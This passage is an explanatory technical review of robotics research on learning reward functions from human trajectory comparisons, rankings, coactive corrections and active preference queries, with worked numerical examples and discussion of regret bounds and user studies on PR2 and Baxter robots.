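# Robotics research on learning reward functions from trajectory comparisons and corrections

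## How robots learn a reward function from people

Reward learning is a branch of robotics and machine learning in which a program uses evidence from a person to estimate what that person wants a robot to do. The evidence can be an example of the task, an answer to a question, or a push on the robot's arm. From about 2012, several research groups looked for kinds of evidence that ordinary users could give quickly. They developed coactive learning, in which users slightly improve the robot's trajectories; active queries, in which users compare trajectories; and methods that use physical corrections as evidence about the robot's objective. The 2017 paper on deep reinforcement learning from human preferences, by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, is closely related but has rather different aims.

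In this literature, a trajectory is the whole path of a robot's motion over time, including its positions and speeds. A reward function assigns each trajectory a number that measures how good it is. Researchers also call it an objective, a score, a utility or, with the sign reversed, a cost. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022), a Stanford doctoral thesis, first defines a trajectory's reward as the sum of the rewards at each time step, and then drops that restriction. Without it, a reward function can, for example, depend only on how close the robot comes to an obstacle at the nearest point of its path.

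Given a reward function, finding a good motion is a search problem. Planners compare candidate paths, while reinforcement learning adjusts the robot's behaviour by trial and error until the robot collects as much reward as it can. With either method, somebody has to supply the reward function, and its quality limits how good the resulting motion can be.

### Writing the rule or showing the motion

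An engineer could in principle write a robot's reward function by hand, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as tasks where this works badly. The function has to take the robot's sensor readings as its input, and it is unclear how anyone would define a well-scrambled egg in those terms. A simpler function that approximates the goal often leads to behaviour that scores well but leaves the person dissatisfied.

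In *Active Reward Learning*, Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014) saw a mild case of this on a real robot hand. They hand-coded a reward for grasping a small, heavy cardboard box, based on reaching a certain total force across the fingertips. The robot learned to pick the box up reliably in two trials, and succeeded in ten of fifteen grasps at the end of a third. But it did not keep the box in the right orientation. The reward did not cover orientation, which the researchers thought would be hard to hand-code using force readings alone.

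Another problem in a home is the number of rules. A robot should carry a glass of water upright, without jerks, and away from electronics, and it should move heavy things around fragile ones, never over them. Which rules matter depends on what is on the table. Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, tried coding some of these preferences into a planner as a baseline. Keeping a glass upright was easy to specify, but the rule about heavy and fragile objects was not. On household tasks, the hand-coded planner averaged 0.44 on a ranking measure that reaches 1 when a program orders trajectories as well as the experts' ratings allow.

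A person could instead demonstrate the desired motion in full, but this is hard to do with a robot arm. Jain and colleagues worked with two research robots, PR2 and Baxter, each with two seven-jointed arms. Six numbers specify a gripper's position and tilt, so an arm with seven joints can hold a mug in the same place and at the same angle with its elbow in many different positions. Some of those postures are contorted and make the next movement awkward. A demonstrator therefore has to choose the posture of the whole arm at every moment and keep the sequence smooth. Even a crude path of ten waypoints requires seventy joint angles. Jain and colleagues compare the task to web search, where few people could name the best page for a query but most can tell which of two results is better.

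Even people who are practiced with the controls may not demonstrate the behavior they want from a robot. Bıyık cites research suggesting that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drive themselves. If so, even a flawless recording of someone's driving would be a misleading guide to the reward function they have in mind.

Inverse reinforcement learning is the standard way to get a reward function from demonstrations. It starts with behaviour that is already good and looks for a reward function that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for the best behaviour. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) describes a version in which the program guesses a reward function, computes the robot's best behaviour under that guess, and then revises the guess so that the expert's demonstration scores higher than all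 the robot's behaviour so far. It repeats this until the robot's behaviour is close enough to the expert's. Demonstrations alone don't determine the reward function, because one that gives every trajectory the same number makes all behaviour optimal, including the expert's. Methods rule out this trivial solution by requiring the expert's demonstration to outscore the alternatives by some margin, or by a similar device. The advantage over plain imitation is that a reward function still applies when the robot's surroundings change. The weakness is the assumption that the demonstration was close to the best possible, which is hard to defend when an amateur is controlling a robot with seven joints.

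### A mug and a laptop

Most of the robotics work makes the reward function simpler than it has to be. Researchers choose a list of features, which are measurable properties of a trajectory, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them:

R(trajectory) = w₁ × (feature 1) + w₂ × (feature 2) + …

The reward weights w₁, w₂ and so on determine how much each feature counts. Learning what a person wants then means estimating these weights, which a program can do from little data. Jain and colleagues use a weighted sum throughout. Bıyık allows more general functions but experiments mostly with weighted sums, because tracking the uncertainty about every weight, as the thesis does, becomes infeasible when there are many.

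Suppose a robot arm has to carry a mug of coffee past an open laptop. Each trajectory is described by two features, its distance from the laptop and its height above the table, in arbitrary units. Trajectory A stays far from the laptop and high above the table, with features (3, 2). Trajectory B passes lower and closer to the laptop, with features (1, 1). The user's true weights are (2, −1), so each unit of distance adds two points to the reward and each unit of height subtracts one.

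R(A) = 2 × 3 − 1 × 2 = 4

R(B) = 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1

The user prefers A by three points, even though A does worse on height. The robot can measure the features but does not have the weights. If it wrongly guessed (0, −1), so that only height mattered, A would score −2 and B −1, and the robot would choose B and carry the coffee right next to the keyboard. The choice of features matters as much, because no setting of these two weights could express a preference about how far the mug tilts.

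### Allowing for mistakes

Someone with these weights ought to pick A over B every time. Real people get distracted, or misjudge a motion on a screen, and they do so more often when the two options are nearly as good as each other. The usual way to put this into mathematics is the noisily rational model, which assumes that people choose better options more often, with errors likelier when the options are close in reward. For two trajectories it takes the form of the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952:

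P(user picks A) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

The probability depends only on the difference in reward between the two trajectories. For the mug the difference is 3, so the user picks A with probability 1/(1 + e⁻³), or about 0.95, and would answer wrongly about one time in twenty. If the difference were 0.5, the probability would fall to 0.62, and if the rewards were equal, it would be 0.5. Christiano and colleagues compare the formula to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other.

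A learning program starts from the user's answer and uses the formula to look for weights under which that answer was likely. If the user's weights were (0, −1), the probability of picking A would have been only 0.27, so that choice counts against those weights and in favour of (2, −1). One answer is weak evidence, so the program combines many by multiplying their probabilities under each set of weights.

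Many versions multiply the difference in reward by a number called the rationality coefficient, which represents how careful the person is. When it is zero, the person answers at random, and as it grows, mistakes disappear. A user with weights (4, −2) and a coefficient of 1 behaves exactly like a user with weights (2, −1) and a coefficient of 2, so researchers cannot tell strong preferences from careful answers by the choices alone. This is usually harmless because doubling every weight doesn't change the ranking of trajectories.

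Bıyık treats a demonstration, like a comparison, as a noisy choice, in this case among all the trajectories the person could have produced. A program can therefore combine demonstrations and comparisons to learn the reward function.

The model is convenient, but it implies that people stop making mistakes once one option is much better, when in fact a person can press the wrong button at any time. Christiano and colleagues correct for this by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. In the mug example, this would lower the probability of choosing A from 0.95 to about 0.91.

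### Rankings and ratings before 2015

*Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) introduced the first of these systems. It was designed with large swarms of small, cheap robots in mind, for which demonstrations were close to impossible. An expert can judge whether a swarm is behaving well but can hardly act out the part of one member, and often does not know what each member should do. Simulation is also less helpful than usual, because the computation it needs grows faster than the size of the swarm and cheap robots differ from one another. The robot therefore demonstrates behaviours itself. The expert ranks each new behaviour against earlier ones, the program fits weights to the rankings, and the robot uses those weights to search for a better behaviour to show next.

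Each ranking becomes an inequality on the weights. If the expert puts A above B, then A's score should exceed B's by at least 1, with a penalty for every violation. The program groups the robot's sensor and motor readings into clusters and describes a behaviour by the share of time the robot spends in each cluster. Christiano and colleagues later described the features in this line of work as hand-coded, which seems a little unfair, since the method needs no knowledge of the task. However, a cluster of sensor readings has no obvious meaning to a person, unlike a feature such as "distance from the laptop". *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, a paper at the same 2011 conference, also combined preferences with reinforcement learning, but it ranked single actions and did not query a human expert.

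*APRIL*, the 2012 sequel, aimed to save the expert's time. The program scores each candidate behaviour and the current favourite under all the weights that fit the rankings so far. It takes the higher of the two scores for each set of weights, estimates the average, and shows the expert the candidate with the highest average. Akrour and colleagues tested this on two standard simulated problems, driving an underpowered car out of a valley and choosing drug doses for a cancer patient. On both, the method matched inverse reinforcement learning after about 15 rankings. Inverse reinforcement learning reached that level sooner, in about seven rounds for the car and two for the patient, but it started from an expert demonstration. The expert in these tests was a program that always ranked correctly by a fixed criterion, so a person would probably need more than 15 rankings.

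Whole behaviours take a long time to watch, so Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli's *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012) uses short snippets, ten or twenty time steps long in most tasks. Both snippets in a pair begin from the same state, and the expert says which is closer to the behaviour they want. The expert was again a program, though one that made mistakes. The response model resembles the formula above, but uses a bell curve where Bradley-Terry has exponentials. The program learns a target behaviour directly and never estimates a reward function. On the car problem, random selection needed more than 500 questions to match 50 carefully chosen ones. Choosing questions carefully made hardly any difference on two of the four test problems, balancing a bicycle and swinging a two-link robot into a handstand.

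Daniel and colleagues argued that people should rate a robot's attempts rather than compare them. A comparison with the previous best attempt yields only one bit of information, whereas a classic psychology review they cite put people's capacity to tell simple stimuli apart at between 1.6 and 3.9 bits. So they asked the expert for a numerical rating, between −1000 and 1000 in the grasping experiment, and used a statistical model to account for noise in the ratings. The robot asked for a rating only when its estimate of the reward was too uncertain. It learned to grasp the box the right way round after 6 ratings in one trial and 12 in another. A third trial took 27 because a thumb joint broke halfway through and the robot had to find a new grip. The robot then learned to pick up a wooden pestle using the reward function from the first trial, with no further ratings. Three trials are very few,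 but the use of a real robot hand and a human rater makes this result more persuasive than another test on a simulated car.

Jain and colleagues presented the first version of their work on coactive learning at a machine-learning conference in 2013, published the full journal article in 2015, and posted its text online in January 2016. Researchers at the time saw this work as part of one movement. A poster for *Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014) lists the 2012 papers on rankings and snippets alongside 2013 work from Jain's group. Christiano and colleagues released their paper in June 2017 and acknowledged in it that their basic approach followed Akrour's and that their way of asking for feedback was close to Wilson's. Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues published their paper on active queries in July 2017, and Andrea Bajcsy and colleagues published theirs on physical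 corrections that November. The 2017 papers appeared so close together that they are better read as parallel work based on shared ideas than as steps in a sequence.

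## Coactive learning from slightly improved trajectories

Coactive learning relies on people often being able to improve a bad answer even when they can't produce the best one. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012) introduced it in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, with web search in mind. Suppose a search engine lists results A, B, C and D, and the user clicks on B and D. The user would presumably have preferred a list that began B, D, A, C. That list is probably not the best possible, but it is better than the one shown, and the user supplied it without extra work. People give the same sort of evidence when they turn down a recommended film and rent another, or fix a few phrases in a machine translation. Shivaswamy and Joachims guessed that the approach would also suit personal robots.

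The closest earlier model was the "dueling bandits" setting, in which a program picks two options and the user says which is better. In coactive learning, the user supplies one of the two options, which can be one the program would have taken a long time to find.

Coactive learning from clicks depends on the clicks producing better rankings. Shivaswamy and Joachims checked this with data from an earlier study, in which 16 undergraduates each used Google to answer ten questions. For each question, they took the first list of results and moved everything the student had clicked on to the top, including pages that turned up only after the student reworded the query. Five assessors had ranked the pages by relevance. By their rankings, the rearranged list was better than the original for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%. In most of the remaining cases, the list didn't change because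 the student had clicked on nothing or only on the top result. About a third of the students had received Google's top ten in reverse order, and another third had received it with the first two results swapped. Their clicks were reliable too. The journal version, *Coactive Learning*, stresses that such feedback is available in large quantities, unlike perfect answers. This is good evidence about web search, but repositioning a robot arm with seven joints takes skill, unlike clicking on a link.

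### Measuring an improvement

The theory needs a way to express how good the user's improvements are. It measures them against the regret, which is the reward lost by acting on the robot's proposal instead of the best trajectory. Feedback is α-informative if the user's trajectory recovers at least a fraction α of that loss, give or take some slack ξ:

R(user's trajectory) − R(proposal) ≥ α × (R(best) − R(proposal)) − ξ

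In the mug example, suppose the robot proposes B, with a reward of 1, and the user returns A, with a reward of 4. If A is the best trajectory available, the user recovers the whole loss and α is 1. If the arm could also have followed a trajectory C, with features (5, 3) and a reward of 7, the user recovers three of the six lost points and α is 0.5. The slack covers mistakes, such as when the robot proposes A, the best trajectory available, and the user accidentally replaces it with B. The reward then falls by 3, so the slack is 3.

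Any behaviour fits this definition if the slack is large enough, so the definition doesn't restrict how people might behave until someone measures the slack. The learning algorithm doesn't need the values of α or ξ, which appear only in the analysis.

### The preference perceptron

Shivaswamy and Joachims' basic algorithm is the preference perceptron, a relative of a classic method for training classifiers. In each round the robot proposes the trajectory that scores highest under its current weights. The user returns a better one, and the robot updates its weights:

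new weights = old weights + features of the user's trajectory − features of the proposal

In the mug example, the robot with the incorrect weights (0, −1) scores trajectories by height alone, so it proposes B. The user returns A instead.

(0, −1) + (3, 2) − (1, 1) = (2, 0)

Under the new weights, A scores 6 and B scores 2, so the robot proposes A. One correction has reduced its regret from 3 to 0. If C had also been available, the robot would have scored it at 10 and proposed it next, even though the user had never shown it a trajectory that good.

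The weights (2, 0) are still wrong, because the user prefers to keep the mug low and the robot's score now doesn't depend on height. This does no harm until the robot has to choose between A and a lower trajectory that is just as far from the laptop, with features (3, 1). It scores both at 6. If it proposes A, the user returns the lower one and the weights become (2, −1), which are exactly the user's own. The exact match is a coincidence of these numbers, but in general the user only has to correct errors that affect what the robot proposes.

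A weakness of this rule is that the robot keeps no record of how much evidence supports its weights. If the user accidentally replaced A with B after the first correction, the weights would go straight back to (0, −1).

### Why average regret falls

Shivaswamy and Joachims proved that the robot's average regret over T rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. In their short proof, each trajectory's features form a vector of length at most L, and Δ is the feature vector of the user's trajectory minus that of the proposal. The weights start at zero.

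The first step shows that the weights can't grow quickly. After each update,

|new weights|² = |old weights|² + 2 (old weights · Δ) + |Δ|²

The middle term is never positive, because the robot proposed the trajectory that scored highest under the old weights and the user's trajectory can't have scored higher. The last term is at most 4L². After T rounds, the squared length is therefore at most 4L²T, so the length is at most 2L√T.

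The second step takes the dot product of the final weights with the user's true weights, w\*. Each update added Δ, and w\* · Δ is the reward the user gained by making that correction, so the dot product equals the user's total improvement. A dot product can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, so the total improvement is at most 2L|w\*|√T.

Finally, α-informative feedback means that α times the total regret is at most the total improvement plus the total slack. Dividing by αT gives

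average regret ≤ 2L|w\*| / (α√T) + (average slack) / α

Informally, if a robot kept making serious errors, it would receive large corrections, which would add up to weights closely aligned with the user's, and the robot would then stop making those errors.

Halving the first term takes four times as many corrections. The second term shrinks only if the user's mistakes become rarer or smaller. Shivaswamy and Joachims saw both effects in simulations with search data from Yahoo. When the simulated user's preferences followed a weighted sum exactly, regret approached zero, and it was much less than ten times as high with an α of 0.1 as with an α of 1. When the simulated user followed human relevance ratings that no weighted sum could fit, regret levelled off above zero. The perceptron still beat a standard ranking method for most of the run, and it took about 30 minutes, compared with about 20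 hours for the other method.

The guarantee is loose. If A and B are the only trajectories for the mug, L is √13, |w\*| is √5, and the bound with perfect feedback is about 16/√T. The robot can't lose more than 3 points in a round, so the bound is uninformative for the first 28 rounds. In the example, the robot needed only one correction. The theorem shows that the robot will eventually learn, but experiments are needed to find out how fast.

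Shivaswamy and Joachims also proved a matching lower bound, showing that no algorithm can beat 1/√T in general. Their proof gives each round a new feature and two options, then sets the user's weight on that feature so that the user prefers the option the robot did not choose. Because the feature is new each time, nothing the robot learns in one round helps it in the next. The proof needs as many features as there are rounds, whereas a real robot reuses a fixed list of features. Mathematicians have since shown that such a robot can do much better than 1/√T in the long run.

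### Teaching PR2 and Baxter

Jain and colleagues, among them Joachims, applied the preference perceptron to robot arms. A user who can't demonstrate an ideal motion, they argued, can still fix part of a bad one. The robot plans several trajectories, ranks them by its current weights, and shows them in a simulator before anything moves. The user then has up to three ways to improve on the top trajectory:

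- Re-ranking. The user watches the trajectories in order on a screen and clicks on the first that is better than the robot's favourite.
- Moving the arm by hand. When someone holds Baxter's wrist, its motors cancel the arm's weight, and the user can easily move it to correct one waypoint of the planned path.
- Editing on a screen. PR2 has no such weightless mode, so its users drag a bad waypoint to a better place in a 3D display.

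Moving a waypoint is most useful when every trajectory on the list is bad, or when the best one has a small flaw. The user corrects the plan rather than a motion in progress. However, Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa (2021) point out in *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* that later work on pushing a moving robot produced a very similar update rule.

The reward is a weighted sum with far more terms than in the mug example. Jain and colleagues describe each object by properties such as heavy, fragile, sharp, hot, liquid or electronic. The robot learns four weights for each pairing of a property of the carried object with a property of a nearby object: three for the distance between the objects along each axis, and one for whether the carried object passes directly overhead. A mug of coffee is hot and liquid, and a laptop is fragile and electronic. A correction that moves the mug away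 from the laptop changes the weights for liquids near electronics, so the robot will also keep a glass of water farther from a phone. Another 75 features describe the arm's posture, the tilt and shaking of the carried object, and its distance from surrounding surfaces.

No planner could search every possible trajectory for such an arm, so the robot generates a sample with a standard method that grows random collision-free paths, then sorts the sample by score. The software adds imaginary obstacles to force the planner to find more varied routes.

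### How well it worked

Jain and colleagues tested the system on 35 household tasks with PR2 and 16 grocery checkout tasks with Baxter. The tasks included pouring water, moving eggs, and passing a knife near a person. Experts had rated 3,400 trajectories from 1 to 5. The main score is the rating of the trajectory a program ranked first, divided by the highest rating available. These are averages over 20 rounds of feedback, with no earlier training:

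| Method | Baxter, grocery | PR2, household |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary planner that ignores preferences | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Hand-coded rules | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Learning that treats each correction as optimal | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Coactive learning | 0.89 | 0.85 |

The lowest possible rating was 1, so even the worst choice would score 0.2 when the best trajectory had a 5. Coactive learning still scored much higher than the other methods. The hand-coded rules scored a fairly good 0.77 on Baxter when the task was to protect nearby objects, but only 0.33 on tasks with a person close by, where coactive learning scored 0.90.

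The comparison in the third row tests the central idea most directly. Jain and colleagues trained maximum margin planning, a method that requires an expert's demonstration to outscore every alternative, on the same kind of feedback. When a user improves a trajectory slightly in each round, the method is trained to score each version above all others, so its requirements increasingly contradict one another. The result shows that treating small improvements as perfect demonstrations is a mistake. It doesn't show that coactive learning beats learning from real demonstrations, because the comparison included none.

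Jain, Wojcik and colleagues (2013) tested each group of features separately in *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement*, an earlier version of the work that used only Baxter. Every group beat the hand-coded rules. The 28 features that describe how the carried object tilts and shakes scored 0.86 on their own, nearly as much as the 0.89 for the full set. This suggests that much of the preference in these tasks was for smooth, level motion, a preference that is easier to learn than which objects to keep apart.

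The robots' learning also carried over to new tasks. A robot trained on similar tasks started with better trajectories than an untrained one, though the untrained robot caught up as both received more feedback. Robots had more difficulty when both the object and its surroundings were new than when only one was. Jain and colleagues also trained a program directly on the experts' ratings, which would be impractical in a home. On new tasks, this program did better than coactive learning at first, but it couldn't improve because it received no feedback on them, and coactive learning overtook it after about five corrections.

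### What seven users can show

Five undergraduates then trained Baxter on ten grocery tasks, and two others trained PR2 on household tasks. None had worked on the project. They gave feedback until they were satisfied with the robot's top trajectory. On Baxter, each task took an average of about three re-rankings, two corrections by hand, and 5.5 minutes. The slowest user averaged 7.8 minutes and the fastest 4.6. Users moved the arm by hand more often on the harder tasks.

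This shows that people outside the research team can teach a real robot in a few minutes. But Jain and colleagues did not ask anyone to demonstrate the tasks in full, so the study doesn't show whether improving a trajectory is easier than demonstrating one, which is the claim that motivates the approach. I expect improving one to be easier for an arm with seven joints, but the comparison would not have been difficult to run.

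The evidence that robots need to learn individual tastes is also weak. The Baxter users rated their own trajectories 3.8 out of 5 on average and one another's 3.6. Jain and colleagues concluded that preferences varied only marginally. If so, one well-trained robot might have satisfied all five users.

The PR2 results are even weaker evidence about ordinary users. The study required both participants to know the 3D software already, and users still found it harder to correct waypoints on a screen than to move Baxter's arm. Jain and colleagues therefore reported no training times for PR2.

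### When the assumptions fail

The regret bound assumes that the user's reward is a weighted sum of features the robot already has. Suppose the user corrects a trajectory because the mug is tilting, but the robot measures only distance and height. The correction still changes the weights on distance and height, by the amount those features differ between the two trajectories. In the theory this counts as slack, and more careful users would not reduce it. Jain and colleagues' long list of features makes missing features less likely, and later researchers let users name new ones. The experiments also gave the robot complete knowledge of its surroundings, including which objects were fragile or electronic. A robot in a home would have to work this out from its cameras.

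The bound also assumes that the planner finds the best trajectory under the current weights. Jain and colleagues' proof uses this assumption to show that the middle term is never positive. Their robots rank only a sample of trajectories, which is enough for re-ranking because the user chooses from a list whose top entry already has the highest score. But a user who moves the arm by hand can create a trajectory outside the sample, and the robot might score it above its own proposal. In that case the weights already favored the correction and the planner failed to find it, but the rule changes the weights anyway.

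*Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving* (Goetschalckx, Fern and Tadepalli, 2014) addresses this problem and also considers users who can make only small, local changes. Its standard example is a delivery route through many cities. Neither the program nor the expert can find the best route, but the expert can keep swapping pairs of roads until no swap helps enough to be worth the effort. The program only has to propose a route that no single swap would improve under its current weights. If it scores the expert's final route above its own, it learns from an earlier route in the expert's sequence on which the program and the expert disagree.

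Goetschalckx and colleagues also bounded the number of changes the expert has to make, rather than regret. This number is closer to what a user would notice. With the ordinary perceptron, the average number of changes per problem falls as 1/√T. If the program multiplies each update by the number of changes the expert made, the average falls as 1/T, so the total stays below a fixed limit however long the expert uses the system.

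Larger updates can overshoot, however. If the user needed three adjustments to turn B into A, the mug robot's weights would jump from (0, −1) to (6, 2), and the robot would start to favour carrying the mug high. In tests on four kinds of problem, the effort-weighted rule usually did best when the feedback was noisy, but it did worst on planning routes for several salespeople with noise-free feedback. Goetschalckx and colleagues suspected that the large early corrections had too much influence. Limiting the expert's effort per problem largely fixed this on a web-ranking task. The experts in all these tests were programs, so the theory of local improvement has not yet been tested with people and a robot arm.

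### Edited text and tighter bounds

Much of the recent work on coactive feedback concerns text. *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback* (Tucker, Brantley and colleagues, 2024, again with Joachims) treats a user's edits to a draft as an improvement that need not be perfect. It extends the regret theorem beyond weighted sums, replacing the term that shrinks as 1/√T with the average loss of whatever method the program uses to learn from pairs of texts. The guarantee is therefore only as good as that method, and the paper gives no closed formula for a neural network. In experiments on film reviews, summaries and a chat assistant, with models of up to 13 billion parameters, coactive learning was faster than the usual training on comparisons between two of the model's own answers. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) analyses several other algorithms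 for learning from edits.

*CueLearner* (2025) takes a similar approach for agents that choose actions. A trainer indicates how an action should change, and a neural network learns to predict these changes. The agent can then apply the predicted change several times to refine an action without asking the trainer again. It learns a model of the feedback itself, whereas Jain and colleagues' robots learn a weighted sum that scores whole trajectories.

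Mathematical progress has been faster in online inverse linear optimization, a nearly identical problem in which a program recommends an option, sees an expert's choice, and tries to match the expert's hidden weights. Researchers usually assume that the expert's choice is the best available. For years, their bounds on total regret either grew with the number of rounds or were finite but enormous. *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, September 2026) gave a fast algorithm whose total regret is at most a fixed multiple of d, the number of features. An AI system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro found the main proof from a single prompt. The bound requires only that the expert's choice be at least as good as the recommendation in every round, which coactive feedback satisfies when the user makes no mistakes.

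The same month, *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026) reduced the dependence to √d, the best possible. However, the result holds only for perfect experts, the algorithm is impractically slow, and the constant is about two million. In October, *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026) lowered the limit to 13√d with an efficient algorithm that again allows for imperfect experts.

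When the expert is imperfect, these limits apply to regret measured against what the expert chose. *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search* (2026) separates this regret from the reward the expert gives up by not choosing the best option. The 2012 definition connects the two quantities. If every correction recovers at least a fraction α of the loss, total regret against the best trajectory is at most 13√d/α, and average regret falls as 1/T.

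The practical gain for a household robot is small. With features and weights scaled to a length of at most 1, the 2012 bound on total regret is 2√T/α. For 75 features, this is lower than the new bound for roughly the first 3,000 corrections. At five corrections per task, a user would have to teach the robot about 600 tasks before the new bound became the lower one.

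## Active queries that ask users to compare trajectories

A preference query requires less of the user than coactive learning does. The robot shows two trajectories, and the user only has to say which is better. However, each answer carries at most one bit of information because there are only two possible answers, as Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021) point out in *APReL*, a paper on a software library for this kind of learning. An answer that carries the full bit halves a list of equally likely candidates, so a robot with a thousand candidate reward functions needs at least ten answers, and many more if most of its questions have predictable answers.

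Daniel and colleagues asked for ratings because of this limit. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) kept the comparisons and let the robot choose its questions, an approach called active learning. Its main example was driving, where the robot can ask about situations that drivers seldom meet, such as a choice between two bad outcomes. Sadigh's doctoral thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), gives the fullest account of the method.

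### How the robot chooses a question

The robot starts with a belief that assigns a probability to every possible set of reward weights. In Sadigh's version, this initial belief is uniform over all weight vectors of length at most 1. The limit on length doesn't exclude any ranking of trajectories.

For the mug, suppose the robot has narrowed the possibilities to four equally likely weight vectors. It could ask the user to choose between A, with features (3, 2), and B, with features (1, 1). It could also ask about A and a lower path with features (3, 1), which is just as far from the laptop. The noisily rational model gives these probabilities:

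| Weights | Picks A over B | Picks the lower path over A |
|---|---|---|
| (2, −1) | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| (2, 0) | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| (0, −1) | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| (0, −2) | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.71 |

Two candidates rate A higher and two rate B higher, so either answer would count against half of them. The question about height is much less useful. Three candidates rate the lower path as better, and (2, 0) rates both paths equally because it gives height no weight, so the likely answer would rule out none of them.

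After the user answers, the robot multiplies each candidate's probability by the chance that a user with those weights would have given that answer, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the user picks A over B, the four probabilities change from 0.25 each to about 0.41, 0.42, 0.12 and 0.05. Most of the remaining doubt is about whether the user cares about height as well as distance. A good next question would offer a path one unit farther from the laptop but three units higher. A user with weights (2, 0) would probably accept that trade, and one with weights (2, −1) would probably refuse it.

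Sadigh and colleagues score a question by the volume removed, which is how much probability the answer would remove before the rescaling. Answer A would leave a total of 0.58 and remove 0.42, while answer B would remove 0.58. The robot can't control which answer it gets, so the question's score is the smaller number, 0.42. The height question scores 0.29. If the robot instead crossed out every candidate that disagreed with the answer, the question about A and B would remove half of the candidates whichever answer the user gave, and the answer "lower" to the height question would remove none.

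A real robot has infinitely many weight vectors and pairs of trajectories to consider. Sadigh's program draws a random sample of weight vectors from the belief and averages over them. It also builds its own pairs, whereas earlier programs had usually searched a fixed list. In the driving example, a question consists of a scenario, which sets the starting positions and the other car's movements, and two sequences of controls for the user's car. The score changes smoothly with these controls, so the program can start with a rough pair and keep adjusting it in whatever direction raises the score. Because the program computes the motion from the controls, both trajectories remain physically possible. However, it can get stuck on a pair that no small adjustment improves, even when a much better pair exists.

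The robot chooses questions greedily, picking the best next one without planning those after it. Sadigh proved that if the best possible strategy removes a certain volume in k questions, the greedy robot removes at least 1 − ε of that volume in k × ln(1/ε) questions. With ε = 0.05, it removes at least 95% of the volume with about three times as many questions. The proof relies on diminishing returns, meaning that a question never removes more volume later than it would have earlier. It ignores sampling errors and assumes that the program always finds the best available pair. Sadigh also notes that even a perfect search could make little progress if the possible trajectories don't differ in useful ways.

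### Tests in a driving simulator

Sadigh tested the method on a simulated road with two cars. The reward had five features: distance from the edges of the road, lane keeping, speed, heading, and distance from the other car. A program with hidden weights stood in for the user and answered every question correctly. Sadigh measured success by alignment, the cosine of the angle between the learned weights and the true ones. The average alignment over the robot's belief starts at 0 and reaches 1 when the robot has learned the weights exactly.

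The method learned better than both alternatives in the test (p < 0.0001 for each comparison). One alternative drew two weight vectors from the current belief and asked the user to compare the best trajectory for each, without checking that the question would be informative. The other used volume removal but chose its questions from a fixed sample of trajectory pairs. After 200 questions, the method's belief was close to the true weights.

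Sadigh also let the programs ask about any combination of features, including ones no car could produce. Choosing questions carefully still helped, but building new ones no longer did. A fixed sample can cover the values of five features well enough, and searching it never gets stuck at a local optimum. The case for building questions therefore depended on how hard it was to cover real trajectories with a sample, and later experiments weakened that case.

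In a later study with people, each participant answered ten questions, and the answers updated a belief about the weights that started from reference values. Participants then used a seven-point scale to rate trajectories planned with the learned weights, slightly altered weights, and heavily altered weights. They preferred the trajectories from the learned weights, but those weights were very similar for most participants. Sadigh concluded that the study did not yet show that people could personalize a car this way, and attributed this to the limited features and simulator. The shared starting point may also have contributed, since ten answers may not have moved the weights far. The study didn't test random questions, so it can't show whether selecting the questions carefully helped these users.

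### Questions that people cannot answer

Suppose a robot wants to know how fast to reach for a plate, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second seems equally likely. Volume removal favours a question that divides the range in half, such as 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, objected that no one could tell these two motions apart. They also proved that a pair of identical trajectories gets the highest possible score:

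P(user picks the first) = 1 / (1 + exp(0)) = 0.5, whatever the weights

volume removed by either answer = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5

No question can do better, because the probabilities of the two answers add up to 1, so the smaller volume can't exceed one half. Asking the mug's user to choose between A and A therefore scores 0.5, while asking about A and B scores 0.42. Yet the answer to the first question multiplies all four probabilities by 0.5, and rescaling returns them to 0.25, so the robot learns nothing. Sadigh's guarantee is also less reassuring as a result, since ten such questions would remove 99.9% of the volume without teaching the robot anything.

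The method still worked in practice. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the search usually getting stuck on a more informative question before it reached an identical pair. The flaw also depends on the logistic curve, which the theorem assumes. To speed up the sampling, Sadigh's thesis replaces that curve with min(1, exp(reward of the chosen trajectory − reward of the other)), which leaves candidates that agree with the answer untouched and reduces the weight of the rest. With this formula, an identical pair removes nothing because exp(0) is 1.

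Bıyık and colleagues proposed choosing questions by information gain instead:

information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer given the weights)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. It is 1 for a coin flip and 0 for a certain answer. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the user will say. The second is the user's own uncertainty, averaged over the candidates. A good question is hard for the robot to predict but easy for the user to answer. For the mug:

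| Question | Robot's uncertainty | User's uncertainty | Information gain | Volume removal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0.98 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
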